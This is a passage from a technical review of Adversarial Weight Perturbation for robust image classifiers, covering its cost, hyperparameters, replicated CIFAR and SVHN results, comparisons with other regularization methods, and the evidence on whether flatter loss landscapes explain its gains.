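The method doesn't attack the images again after the weights move. This makes no difference in the worked example, because the worst input for a linear model depends only on the signs of the weights, and the shift doesn't change them. But if the weights were $(2, 0.1)$, the shift would turn the second weight negative, and the attacker would do better to raise the second number of the input than to lower it. The loss would rise from 0.300 to 0.339 with the old attacked input and to 0.351 with a fresh attack, so skipping the fresh attack would miss about a quarter of the increase.

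Wu and colleagues criticized earlier landscape plots for this same shortcut, but AWP moves the weights much less than their own plots do. The plots move every filter by up to its full norm, while AWP typically moves a layer by 1% or less, so an adversarial example made for the original weights is much more likely to remain close to the worst case. Stutz and colleagues measure flatness with a more thorough search that changes inputs and weights together for 20 steps, with ten restarts per batch, but this would be far too slow for training.

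The second shortcut is to compute the gradient as if both the attacked inputs and the shift were constants. Danskin's theorem, the usual justification for this in adversarial training, requires a fixed set of allowed perturbations. Here the set depends on the weights, since a layer with a larger norm may move further. Including that dependence in the worked example with one input would give $(2.0090, 1.0097)$ instead of $(2.0104, 1.0104)$, a correction about as large as the whole effect of AWP on the first weight. But the missing term always points along the layer's own weight vector, so in a layer that feeds into batch normalization, it would change the length of that vector and leave the network's outputs essentially the same.

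The trainer finds a new $v$ for every batch, although the objective has a single $v$ for the whole training set. A shift chosen for one batch can raise the loss on that batch more than a shift chosen for the whole set, so the loss at the shifted weights, averaged over batches, is at least as high as in the objective. Smaller batches bring the procedure closer to a separate shift for each image.

### AWP with TRADES, MART and RST

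AWP can be added to other forms of adversarial training by replacing $w$ with $w+v$ throughout their loss. For TRADES, Wu and colleagues obtain

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{w+v}(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_{w+v}(x_i)\,\|\,f_{w+v}(x_i')\big)\Big\}$$

where CE is the cross-entropy and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence. PGD now looks for the altered image whose prediction differs most from the prediction on the original, without using the label. The weight step then raises the whole expression, and the final gradient lowers the whole expression at the shifted weights.

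In AT-AWP, the loss is computed only on altered images. The TRADES-AWP loss also includes the cross-entropy on unaltered images, which the weight shift can raise. Training therefore also has to keep accuracy on unaltered images stable under small changes to the weights.

For MART, PGD uses the cross-entropy loss, while the weight step and the final gradient use the MART loss. RST uses the TRADES loss, so the trainer runs TRADES-AWP on the combined data.

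### The cost of the extra step

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues reported that AWP increases training time by about 8%. Reviewers doubted that the increase was so small. One expected the extra backward pass to double the training time, and another thought that AWP might take more than twice as long as plain adversarial training.

A count of forward-backward passes through the network supports the lower figure. Plain adversarial training with PGD-10 needs ten passes for the attack and one for the update. Because AWP reuses the attacked images, it adds only one more pass, raising the total from eleven to twelve, an increase of 9%. The same step would double the computation in ordinary training, where each update takes only one pass. *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Tao Li and colleagues, 2024)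 describes this doubling for sharpness-aware minimization, which applies the same kind of weight step to unaltered inputs.

The extra cost depends on how often the trainer repeats each part. Wu and colleagues use $K_1$ for the number of input steps, $K_2$ for the number of weight steps, and $A$ for the number of alternations between the two. With $A = 2$, the trainer attacks the images, shifts the weights, attacks the images again from a new random start at the shifted weights, and then extends the shift. The approximate number of passes is $A(K_1 + K_2) + 1$:

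| Settings, with $K_1 = 10$ | Passes per update | Increase over plain adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| $K_2 = 1$, $A = 1$ (default) | 12 | 9% |
| $K_2 = 5$, $A = 1$ | 16 | 45% |
| $K_2 = 10$, $A = 1$ | 21 | 91% |
| $K_2 = 1$, $A = 2$ | 23 | 109% |
| $K_2 = 1$, $A = 3$ | 34 | 209% |

### Which settings matter

Wu and colleagues varied the number of weight steps and alternations on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct ResNet-18, training for 200 epochs and testing with PGD-20. Taking five or ten weight steps instead of one gave almost the same test robustness. With one alternation, AT-AWP reached 55.39% robustness at its best checkpoint, and two or three alternations added little. The researchers kept the number of input steps at ten because earlier work had found PGD-10 effective.

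If the loss is nearly linear over such short distances, the uphill direction hardly changes along the way, which would explain the result for weight steps. In the worked example with two inputs, further weight steps would raise the average loss by less than 0.0001, even with a much larger $\gamma$ than usual. The result for alternations is more informative because it suggests that not attacking the images again, the most obvious shortcut, has little effect on test robustness for this network. Small effects could have gone undetected, though, since the standard deviation over five runs of AT-AWP was 0.39 percentage points.

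Measuring the size of the shift with the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) instead of the L2 norm also made almost no difference.

Another possible setting is a warm-up, a period of training before the weight perturbation begins. One reviewer of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* worried that a network under constant worst-case shifts might struggle to learn at all. Wu and colleagues' algorithm shifts the weights from the first batch, but some later code includes a warm-up. In *Geometry-aware Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, the GitHub user yj373 gives example commands for a successor to AWP. These commands use ten weight steps and set the warm-up to 5 for plain adversarial training and MART, but to 0 for TRADES.

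The size limit $\gamma$ has the largest effect. Wu and colleagues found notable improvements for both AT-AWP and TRADES-AWP when $\gamma$ was between 0.001 and 0.005, although the best value differed between the two. This range is a reasonable starting point for a new training method, but $\gamma$ probably still needs tuning.

The upper end of the range is less certain. In a separate comparison, Wu and colleagues report that AT-AWP clearly improves test robustness up to $\gamma = 0.01$. They also report the 55.39% figure with $\gamma = 0.01$ in one place and $\gamma = 0.005$ in another, so it is unclear which value produced it. Stutz and colleagues wrote their own implementation and tried six limits from 0.0005 to 0.02, with one to seven weight steps. A limit of 0.01 with one step worked best, which also supports using a single step.

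If $\gamma$ is too small, the shift barely changes the loss and the landscape stays sharp. If $\gamma$ is too large, the network fits even the training images poorly. At $\gamma = 0.02$, the largest value for which Wu and colleagues plot the landscape, AT-AWP had the flattest landscape and the smallest robustness gap, but training and test robustness had both fallen.

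## How far does it narrow the gap between training and test robustness?

On CIFAR-10, AWP removes most of the gap between training and test robustness, mainly by lowering robustness on the training images. In an independent replication, the gap shrank from 52 to 11 points, and about 8 points of that 41-point reduction came from higher test robustness. Early stopping alone raised test robustness by nearly as much. AWP adds roughly 1 to 3 points of test robustness on CIFAR-10 to methods that already stop early, depending on the network, the training method and the attack.

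### Results on three datasets

Wu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with and without AWP on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each run lasted 200 epochs, and they ran every setting five times. They trained against PGD-10 and tested against PGD-20, and they give $\gamma$ as 0.01. With the L-infinity bound of 8/255, the averages were:

| Dataset | Training | Test robustness, best checkpoint (%) | Test robustness, last checkpoint (%) | Lost after the best (points) | Accuracy on unaltered images, best checkpoint (%) |
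|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Plain | 53.36 | 44.49 | 8.87 | 92.18 |
| SVHN | AWP | 59.12 | 55.87 | 3.25 | 93.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 52.79 | 44.44 | 8.35 | 85.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | AWP | 55.39 | 54.73 | 0.66 | 82.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 27.22 | 20.82 | 6.40 | 56.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | AWP | 30.71 | 30.28 | 0.43 | 54.19 |

At the last checkpoint, AWP raises test robustness by 9.5 to 11.4 points. Early stopping would have recovered much of this without AWP. On CIFAR-10, the gain of 10.29 points breaks down as

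$$10.29 = 8.35 + 2.60 - 0.66$$

Plain adversarial training loses 8.35 points of test robustness between its best checkpoint and the end of training, compared with 0.66 points with AWP. Early stopping also avoids the 8.35-point loss, but the best checkpoint with AWP is still 2.60 points better than the best one without it, or about 260 of the 10,000 test images.

With AWP, the choice of when to stop training matters much less. The network it produces after all 200 epochs is more robust than the best checkpoint of plain adversarial training on all three datasets, by 1.94 points on CIFAR-10, 2.51 on SVHN and 3.06 on CIFAR-100. Someone who can't set aside images for early stopping can therefore train to the end.

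SVHN is a partial exception, since AWP still loses 3.25 points there after its best checkpoint. When the attack is instead bounded in the L2 norm (at 128/255), that loss grows to 4.84 points, from 72.57% to 67.73%, while the plain network loses only 1.84, from 66.87% to 65.03%. AWP is better at both the best and last checkpoints, but it improves the best by more, so robust overfitting gets worse. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the L2 bound, AWP loses less than a point after its best checkpoint, and its best checkpoints beat the plain ones by 3.54 and 4.27 points.

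AWP also changes accuracy on unaltered images. With the L-infinity bound, accuracy on these images fell by 3.57 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.14 on CIFAR-100 at the best checkpoint, but rose on SVHN. With the L2 bound, it rose on all three datasets. To explain these differences, Wu and colleagues suggest that photographs are more complicated than house numbers and that the L2 bound poses an easier problem, but they report no experiment testing either explanation.

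For the CIFAR-10 network at the best checkpoint, AWP gains 2.60 points of accuracy on attacked images and loses 3.57 on unaltered ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than 58% of the images. If the alternative is plain adversarial training run to the end, the threshold is 25%.

### Choosing the checkpoint on the test images

These results use the same test images to select the best checkpoint and to measure its robustness, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. For plain adversarial training, the bias is probably small. When Rice and colleagues selected a checkpoint using 1,000 separate images, its test error was within 0.2 points of the best checkpoint's. The bias could be larger for AWP, because its robustness stays near the peak for many epochs, so more checkpoints have a chance of a lucky high score.

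Comparing AWP's last checkpoint with the best plain one avoids this problem, because only the plain network benefits from checkpoint selection. The difference of 1.94 points is therefore a cautious estimate of what AWP adds to early stopping on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20. AWP may still benefit from some selection, since Wu and colleagues also compared values of $\gamma$ by their test robustness.

### Larger networks and AutoAttack

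PGD-20 closely resembles the training attack, so AutoAttack gives a better measure of the gain. Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, which has 34 layers, each ten times the standard width. They set AWP's $\gamma$ to 0.005. They also used SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs alone.

| Training method | AutoAttack, without AWP (%) | AutoAttack, with AWP (%) | Gain, AutoAttack (points) | Gain, PGD-20 (points) | Gain, SPSA (points) |
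|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.60 | 54.04 | 1.44 | 2.04 | 1.25 |
| TRADES | 53.08 | 56.17 | 3.09 | 2.94 | 2.75 |
| MART | 51.10 | 54.23 | 3.13 | 2.12 | 3.85 |

AWP keeps much of its advantage under SPSA and under AutoAttack, which includes a search that uses no gradients. This suggests that AWP doesn't work just by making the gradient uninformative, as some defences that score well against PGD do. With AWP, MART moves slightly ahead of plain adversarial training under AutoAttack. AWP also reduces ordinary accuracy less than on the PreAct ResNet-18. Ordinary accuracy fell by half a point for plain adversarial training and rose by 0.71 points for TRADES and 0.26 points for MART.

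The scores are again the best that any checkpoint reached. Here Wu and colleagues selected the best score separately for each attack, so a method's PGD-20 and AutoAttack scores may come from different checkpoints.

Wu and colleagues give the TRADES baseline an AutoAttack score of 53.08% and an accuracy of 84.65% on unaltered images. RobustBench lists the original TRADES network with the same AutoAttack score but 84.92% accuracy. The baseline's AutoAttack score therefore seems to come from the original network, and its other scores from a new one. If so, different training settings could explain part of the 3.09-point gain, though probably a small part, since the gain under PGD-20 is almost as large.

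When Wu and colleagues published TRADES with AWP, it was the most robust CIFAR-10 model trained without extra data on AutoAttack's leaderboard, and it still compares fairly well with newer models. In April 2026, the best WideResNet-34-10 that RobustBench listed without extra or generated images scored 58.04%, compared with 56.17% for TRADES with AWP. The early-stopped network from Rice and colleagues scored 53.42%, although it is twice as wide as a WideResNet-34-10.

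### A rerun in 2026

Researchers have since rerun AWP as a baseline for their own methods. In *ExGrad*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained each network for 200 epochs with three random seeds, using $\gamma = 0.01$ throughout. They ran AutoAttack on the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on the test set. Their WideResNet-28-4 is a smaller network, with 28 layers of four times the standard width.

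| Dataset and network | AutoAttack, plain (%) | AutoAttack, AWP (%) | Change (points) | Change on unaltered images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 51.84 | 53.51 | +1.67 | +0.39 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 49.12 | 51.07 | +1.95 | −0.38 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-4 | 24.42 | 25.78 | +1.36 | +0.27 |
| ImageNet-100, WideResNet-28-4 | 44.81 | 43.21 | −1.60 | −2.84 |

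The first row's 1.67 points is close to the original 2020 result of 1.44. Ye and colleagues were promoting a different method, so they had no reason to overstate AWP's benefit.

They also ran TRADES on the smaller network at three settings of $\beta$. The results suggest that AWP does more than exchange ordinary accuracy for robustness, which is what raising $\beta$ does in TRADES. AWP was 1.2 points more robust than TRADES with $\beta = 9$, at almost equal ordinary accuracy. TRADES had 82.40% accuracy on unaltered images and 49.88% under AutoAttack, while AWP had 82.62% and 51.07%.

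On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, AWP made the network worse. This result is less certain than the others because accuracy under PGD-10 fell by only 0.22 points, while the AWP runs had a standard deviation of 1.21 points over three seeds. Ye and colleagues also used a different setup, with a bound of 4/255 and only two attack steps in training, but kept the $\gamma$ they had used on CIFAR. A smaller $\gamma$ might have worked better. Or a fairly small network on harder images may have had little robust overfitting to begin with, so that weight perturbation only made the training images harder to fit. Ye and colleagues don't report the training robustness needed to check this.

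They found that AWP increased training time by more than the 8% that Wu and colleagues reported. On one H100 graphics card, an epoch took 44.2 seconds without AWP and 52.5 seconds with it, an increase of 19%. Early stopping can save time, because on CIFAR-10 the best checkpoint of plain adversarial training comes about halfway through.

### How much of the narrowing is gained test robustness

Stutz and colleagues measured robustness on the training images as well, which is needed to split the narrowing of the gap into its two parts. They tested AWP and many other methods, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs against seven-step PGD and running AutoAttack on the first 1,000 test images. For early stopping, they checked the network every fifth epoch on the last 500 test images. They didn't use those 500 images for the final scores, and this avoids the selection problem in the original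 tests.

Plain adversarial training ended with a robust error of 10.7% on the training images and 62.8% on the test images. With AWP, the errors were 43.1% and 54.3%. The gap therefore fell from 52.1 to 11.2 points:

$$\underbrace{52.1 - 11.2}_{40.9} \;=\; \underbrace{43.1 - 10.7}_{32.4 \text{ (training error rises)}} \;+\; \underbrace{62.8 - 54.3}_{8.5 \text{ (test error falls)}}$$

About 79% of the narrowing came from the training images. Early stopping narrows the gap in much the same way.

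The loss of training robustness does no harm in itself, but because of it the gap narrows by almost five times as much as test robustness improves.

The replication also raises doubts about how AWP was supposed to help. Wu and colleagues wanted training robustness to rise well above the roughly 60% reached with early stopping. In the replication, training robustness with AWP was 56.9% under AutoAttack after all 150 epochs. AutoAttack is stricter than the PGD-10 attack used for the 60% figure, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Still, AWP doesn't seem to have reached a much higher training robustness than early stopping does.

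Early stopping alone achieves almost all of AWP's 8.5-point gain on the test images. It reduced the test error of plain adversarial training from 62.8% to 54.6%. AWP's test error was 54.3% at the end of training, 0.3 points lower than early-stopped plain training, and 53.6% with early stopping, 1.0 point lower.

A difference of one point is too small for this test to detect. With 1,000 images, an error rate near 54% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise because both networks are tested on the same images, and only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. If they disagree on 10 to 20% of the images, the difference has a standard error of 1.0 to 1.4 points. The replication is therefore compatible both with no advantage over early stopping and with the 2.60-point advantage that Wu and colleagues found. Their test used all 10,000 images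 and five runs. The same calculation gives it a standard error of 0.3 to 0.45 points, so their result is unlikely to be due to chance.

Stutz and colleagues concluded that AWP reduces robust overfitting but doesn't prevent it, and that early stopping is still necessary. In their main result, early stopping improved AWP by 0.7 points, almost the same as the 0.66 points in the original CIFAR-10 test. Robust overfitting was clearer when the weight perturbation was too weak. Early stopping therefore improves AWP slightly on CIFAR-10 when $\gamma$ is well chosen, and helps more when it isn't or on a dataset such as SVHN.

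### Other regularization methods

Early stopping is only one of the cheaper alternatives. Wu and colleagues compared AWP with four standard regularization methods on the PreAct ResNet-18, using settings that Rice and colleagues had tuned:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Best checkpoint (%) | Last checkpoint (%) | Unaltered images, best checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.79 | 44.44 | 85.57 |
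| ℓ1 regularization | 51.95 | 48.76 | 82.77 |
| ℓ2 regularization | 51.60 | 47.37 | 81.05 |
| Cutout | 52.78 | 50.37 | 80.99 |
| Mixup | 52.87 | 49.76 | 78.76 |
| AWP | 55.39 | 54.73 | 82.00 |

All four methods reduce the decline after the best checkpoint, but none clearly improves the best checkpoint itself over plain training. With the L2 bound on attacks, mixup did raise the best checkpoint's robustness, from 69.15% to 70.11%, while AWP reached 72.69%. Wu and colleagues reused their L-infinity settings for the L2 tests after finding similar trends, so the other methods might have done better with settings tuned for L2.

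The replication by Stutz and colleagues includes stronger competitors. AutoAugment applies learned combinations of image transformations to the training images. A cyclic schedule raises the learning rate again during training instead of only lowering it. Weight averaging evaluates an average of the weights from different points in training. Self-supervision adds a second training task that needs no labels. Stutz and colleagues report each method with its best settings. All figures except the gap are robust errors, so lower is better:

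| Method | Training error (%) | Test error, end of training (%) | Gap (points) | Test error, early stopping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 10.7 | 62.8 | 52.1 | 54.6 |
| AWP | 43.1 | 54.3 | 11.2 | 53.6 |
| AutoAugment | 47.9 | 54.0 | 6.1 | 53.5 |
| Cyclic schedule | 35.4 | 53.6 | 18.2 | 53.6 |
| Stronger weight decay | 32.8 | 58.1 | 25.3 | 54.8 |
| Self-supervision | 45.0 | 57.1 | 12.1 | 56.8 |
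| TRADES | 15.8 | 56.7 | 40.9 | 53.4 |
| Weight averaging | 10.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 53.0 |

At the end of training, AWP, AutoAugment and the cyclic schedule perform about equally well, and the other methods are at least two points worse. With early stopping, every method except self-supervision has a test error between 53.0% and 54.8%, including plain adversarial training at 54.6%. 1,000 images are too few to rank methods this close.

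The size of the gap is a poor guide to which network to deploy. Weight averaging barely narrows the gap, but with early stopping it has the lowest test error in the table. Self-supervision narrows it almost as much as AWP does, but its early-stopped network is about two points worse than plain adversarial training.

The cyclic schedule adds no computation and, in this experiment, needed no early stopping. That result may depend on the details of the schedule, because Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting under every schedule they tried. Weight averaging adds little computation, but it lost 7 points between its best checkpoint and the end of training, so unlike AWP, it depends on early stopping.

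### Learned smoothing and parameter interpolation

Two later methods are designed to keep the benefit of averaging while preventing the late decline. *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combined weight averaging with knowledge distillation, in which a network learns from another trained network's outputs as well as from the labels. Distillation discourages extreme confidence, and averaging evens out the weights. Across five datasets, both types of bound and three training methods, the combination raised robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points and accuracy on unaltered images by 3.72 to 6.68 points.

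Learned smoothing improves robustness by about as much as AWP does over early stopping, or somewhat less. The methods differ more in ordinary accuracy, which learned smoothing increased but AWP reduced by 3.57 points on CIFAR-10 with the PreAct ResNet-18. Learned smoothing may therefore be the better choice for a system that mostly receives unaltered images, although these figures come from separate experiments.

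Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, average the weights during training. At the end of epoch $n$, they replace the new weights $\theta_n$ with a mixture of these and the previous mixture:

$$\theta'_n = \lambda_n\,\theta'_{n-1} + (1-\lambda_n)\,\theta_n, \qquad \lambda_n = \frac{n+1}{n+10}$$

The next epoch starts from the mixed weights $\theta'_n$, whereas ordinary weight averaging leaves the training path unchanged. The old weights make up 18% of the mixture after the first epoch and 92% after epoch 100. Late in training, each epoch can therefore change the weights only slightly, which limits how closely the network can fit the training images.

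On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the method reached 53.74% accuracy under PGD-20 at its best checkpoint and 52.81% at the end of training. These results also reflect the method's second component, a penalty on differences between the network's outputs for unaltered and attacked images. The penalty seems to contribute little by itself. Under AutoAttack, plain adversarial training scored 46.33%, the penalty alone 46.60%, and the full method 48.80%.

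Liu, Yang and colleagues did not include AWP in their comparison, and the published numbers don't show which method is better. AWP has the higher PGD-20 score at the best checkpoint, 55.39% against 53.74% for the full interpolation method. But AWP's plain baseline was also higher, and AWP improved on it by 2.60 points, while the interpolation method improved on its own baseline by 3.45. The architectures and training settings also differ.

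On a WideResNet-32-10, interpolation without the penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy by 5.48 points on CIFAR-100 but by only 0.57 on CIFAR-10, from 47.78% to 48.35%. Both CIFAR-10 figures are lower than those for plain adversarial training on a similar network, which reached 51.84% in Ye and colleagues' experiments and 52.60% in Wu and colleagues'. A weak baseline leaves more room for improvement, so the large gain on CIFAR-100 may not carry over to a better-tuned setup.

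### Combining AWP with other methods

AWP can be combined with these methods. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), a distillation method used with weight averaging and AWP exceeded the best earlier results on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet-200, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

Ye and colleagues build AWP into their own method, ExGrad. For each batch, ExGrad computes one gradient on the unaltered images, one on the attacked images, and one on the attacked images at the AWP-shifted weights. It then tries a small step along each, measures how the network's margin on the attacked images changes, and uses those changes to combine the three gradients. At its mildest setting, ExGrad beat AWP under AutoAttack by 0.18 and 0.47 points on the two CIFAR-10 networks, 1.75 on CIFAR-100 and 2.15 on ImageNet-100, but took 45% longer per epoch.

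They also removed each gradient in turn on the smaller CIFAR-10 network, at a stronger setting. The full method reached 58.95% accuracy under PGD-20. Accuracy fell to 56.44% without the gradient on unaltered images and to 56.39% without the ordinary adversarial gradient. Without the AWP gradient it fell to 53.37%, nearly the same as the 53.41% of plain adversarial training.

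## Are flatter minima what produces the gain?

The usual explanation of AWP combines three claims: AWP flattens the adversarial loss in weight space, flatter networks are more robust on new images, and the flatness causes that robustness. Measurements support the first claim and, for test robustness, the second. The evidence is less clear that flatter networks have a smaller gap between training and test robustness. Nobody has established that flatness is the cause. Flatter networks also tend to fit their training images less closely, and among networks that fit equally well, flatness predicts very little about the gap.

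### Two measures of flatness

Wu and colleagues judged flatness from the shape of plotted curves. Stutz and colleagues replaced the plots with two numbers, both based on how much the adversarial loss rises when the weights move by $v$:

$$F_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\rho(w+v)\big] - \rho(w), \qquad F_{\text{worst}} = \max_{v}\,\rho(w+v) - \rho(w), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \xi\,\|w_l\|$$

Here $\rho$ is the adversarial loss on 1,000 test images, and $\xi$ limits the shift in each layer to a fraction of that layer's norm. A higher value of either measure means a sharper landscape.

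The average-case measure uses ten random shifts with $\xi = 0.5$, so a layer can move by up to half its norm. PGD attacks the images again after every shift. The worst-case measure searches for the most damaging shift, changing weights and images together, with $\xi = 0.00075$. This radius has to be far smaller because the loss climbs quickly in the worst directions, even at $\xi = 0.005$. (The supplement gives the worst-case radius as 0.003. Both figures are well below the limit of 0.01 that Stutz and colleagues used when training with AWP.)

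### AWP does flatten the loss

AWP reduced the average-case measure from 1.21 to 0.35 and the worst-case measure from 6.48 to 2.68. When Stutz and colleagues trained the plain network again, its worst-case value was 5.1. Single values are therefore noisy, but AWP's is still clearly lower.

AWP ranked only eighth of the 19 methods in the main comparison on the worst-case measure, although it trains against worst-case weight shifts. AutoAugment scored 0.69 and label noise, which gives some training images random labels, scored 0.93, although neither method perturbs the weights. When Stutz and colleagues plotted the loss along adversarial directions, the AWP network looked particularly sharp.

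This may be because AWP takes a single step in weight space during training, while the measure uses a much longer search. AWP may therefore flatten the directions that a single step finds and leave others steep.

### Why Hessian eigenvalues mislead

The largest Hessian eigenvalue might seem a simpler measure of sharpness. But when Stutz and colleagues doubled or halved the plain network's weights, it moved from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 with no change in robustness. If multiplying the weights by $c$ leaves the outputs unchanged, then $L(cw) = L(w)$, and differentiating twice gives

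$$H(cw) = \frac{1}{c^2}\,H(w)$$

Doubling the weights therefore divides every eigenvalue by four, and halving them multiplies it by four.

The eigenvalue is a poor way to compare networks from different training methods, because their weights differ in size. A network trained with Entropy-SGD, which is designed to find flat minima, had an eigenvalue of 5,773, almost three times that of the plain network, yet it was flatter on both relative measures and more robust. Stutz and colleagues also computed these eigenvalues for the loss on unaltered images, which may not have the same curvature as the adversarial loss. Within a single training run, however, the largest eigenvalue rose along with robust overfitting.

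### Flatter networks are more robust on test images

Across all the networks that Stutz and colleagues trained, the average-case measure had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with the adversarial loss on test images. Within TRADES and within AWP, the settings that gave a lower test loss also gave a flatter landscape. During plain adversarial training, the landscape sharpened as soon as robust overfitting began.

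The flatness has to be that of the adversarial loss. With the average-case measure computed on unaltered images, the correlation was only 0.27.

The 0.85 probably overstates the link between flatness and robust accuracy because of two choices Stutz and colleagues made. First, they used test loss instead of robust error because the relationship with robust error is nonlinear. Above the random-guessing loss of about 2.3, lowering the loss mostly makes wrong answers less confident without correcting them. Second, they computed flatness and test loss on the same test images. The relationship was weaker, but still present, when they computed flatness on training images.

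The correlation fell to 0.54 for the worst-case measure. This fits poorly with the usual account of AWP, because the worst-case measure is closer than the other to what AWP minimizes. Stutz and colleagues explain that worst-case flatness is more sensitive to the choice of radius, so it is harder to compare across methods. The noise they saw on retraining supports this, since random variation in a measure weakens its correlation with other quantities. They also found a clearer relationship at the smallest radius, 0.00075, than at larger ones.

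Noise is an incomplete explanation, though. Even at the smallest radius, a few methods, including AWP, didn't follow the trend. If AWP improved robustness by reducing worst-case sharpness, it should be among the methods that fit the trend best.

The instability is itself a problem. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) points out that small changes to a network's training barely affect its performance on new data. A measure that captures the cause of good performance should be similarly stable. If a measure is unstable, researchers will struggle to tell whether its relationship to performance is causal or coincidental.

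### Equally flat networks with different robustness

If flatness determined test robustness, equally flat networks would be equally robust. These figures from Stutz and colleagues' experiments, all taken at the end of training, include several exceptions:

| Method | Average-case measure | Worst-case measure | Robust error, training (%) | Robust error, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 1.21 | 6.48 | 10.7 | 62.8 |
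| AWP | 0.35 | 2.68 | 43.1 | 54.3 |
| Self-supervision | 0.33 | 2.63 | 45.0 | 57.1 |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 1.80 | 46.1 | 58.6 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 1.20 | 43.2 | 48.9 |
| SiLU activation | 1.71 | 4.20 | 5.6 | 60.0 |

Entropy-SGD finds flatter minima than AWP by both measures, but its test error is 4.3 points higher. Its training error is 3.0 points higher, and the other 1.3 points come from a larger gap between training and test error. This fits Wu and colleagues' conclusion that a flat landscape helps only when training robustness is also high.

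The network trained with self-supervision almost matches the AWP network on both flatness measures, but its test error is 2.8 points higher. The network trained with extra unlabelled images is about as flat as the AWP network on average and has the same training error, but its test error is 5.4 points lower. The extra images must have helped in some way that the average-case measure does not capture. The network with SiLU, a smooth replacement for ReLU, is sharper on average than the plainly trained network, but its test error is 2.8 points lower.

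Each result comes from a single network tested on 1,000 images, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. That is less likely for the comparisons with Entropy-SGD and extra images.

### Flatness or a looser fit?

In Stutz and colleagues' results, the most robust methods all had a fairly low value on at least one of the measures. Such a correlation across methods can show that flatness is a useful warning sign, but it can't show that flattening a given network would make it more robust, because the methods differ in more than flatness. Most of them also stop the network from fitting its training images closely, and the flat landscape could be a by-product of that.

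In a rough check using the published figures for the 19 methods, average-case flatness has a rank correlation of 0.87 with training error, so flatter networks tend to make more errors on the training set. Its rank correlation with low test error is weaker, at 0.72. In this set, flatness is therefore a better indicator of how loosely a network fits its training images than of how robust it is on new ones.

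Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, tested the link on a much larger scale. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight settings:

- the architecture (three residual networks)
- the training method (ordinary training, plain adversarial training, TRADES or MART)
- the number of attack steps (one or ten)
- whether training used AWP
- the batch size
- data augmentation
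- extra data
- early stopping

They then computed each measure on the training images and used Kendall's rank correlation to compare it with the robust generalization gap under PGD-10. The correlation is 1 if, in every pair of networks, the one with the higher value of the measure has the larger gap, and −1 if it always has the smaller gap.

If flatter networks tend to have a smaller gap, sharpness should correlate positively with the gap. The second column of results includes only networks with an adversarial training loss of at most 1.5, which excludes those with little robustness. The third compares each network only with others that have a similar adversarial training loss.

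| Measure (higher means sharper, except in the last row) | All networks | Loss at most 1.5 | Similar loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case measure of Stutz and colleagues | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Worst-case rise in adversarial loss | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Worst-case rise, adjusted for weight scale | −0.25 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Sensitivity of robust error to random weight noise | 0.59 | 0.26 | −0.19 |
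| Adversarial loss on training images | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.12 |

Most of the correlations for sharpness were close to zero or negative. Only sensitivity to random noise correlated as expected, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its ability to separate robust from non-robust networks. Among networks with a similar training loss, its correlation was slightly negative.

The adversarial loss on the training images was a much better predictor of the gap. The lower the loss, the larger the gap. This is partly arithmetic, because the gap is calculated from training robustness, which is usually high when training loss is low. But the narrowing of the gap that researchers credit to flatness is partly arithmetic for the same reason.

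These results conflict less with those of Stutz and colleagues than they seem, because Kim and colleagues correlated flatness with the gap rather than the test loss. When Kim and colleagues used test robustness instead, the average-case measure had a correlation of −0.42, so flatter networks tended to be more robust in their experiments too. Their collection also includes ordinarily trained networks, which have almost no robustness on training or test images and therefore almost no gap. This helps explain why sharper networks could have smaller gaps overall.

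Kim and colleagues also calculated correlations by comparing networks that differ only in whether training used AWP, which tests AWP more directly. Among networks with a training loss of at most 1.5, the average correlation with the gap was 0.40 for the worst-case rise in loss, 0.14 for the average-case measure, and −0.87 for the adversarial training loss. In these comparisons, a smaller gap went with lower worst-case sharpness to some extent, but far more consistently with a looser fit to the training images.

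The 0.40 is the best evidence in this study for the flatness explanation, but it is an average over comparisons that vary widely (standard deviation 0.71). Over all networks, including those with little robustness, the average is 0.08.

Such variation is common in studies of this kind. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) examined 24 measures and found that none predicted generalization reliably in every setting, and that averages had hidden the failures. Kim and colleagues' results are limited to residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a fairly weak attack, PGD-10. But when they recalculated the gap with AutoAttack for 30 published networks, it closely tracked the PGD-10 gap for all but two.

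### Flatness around the inputs

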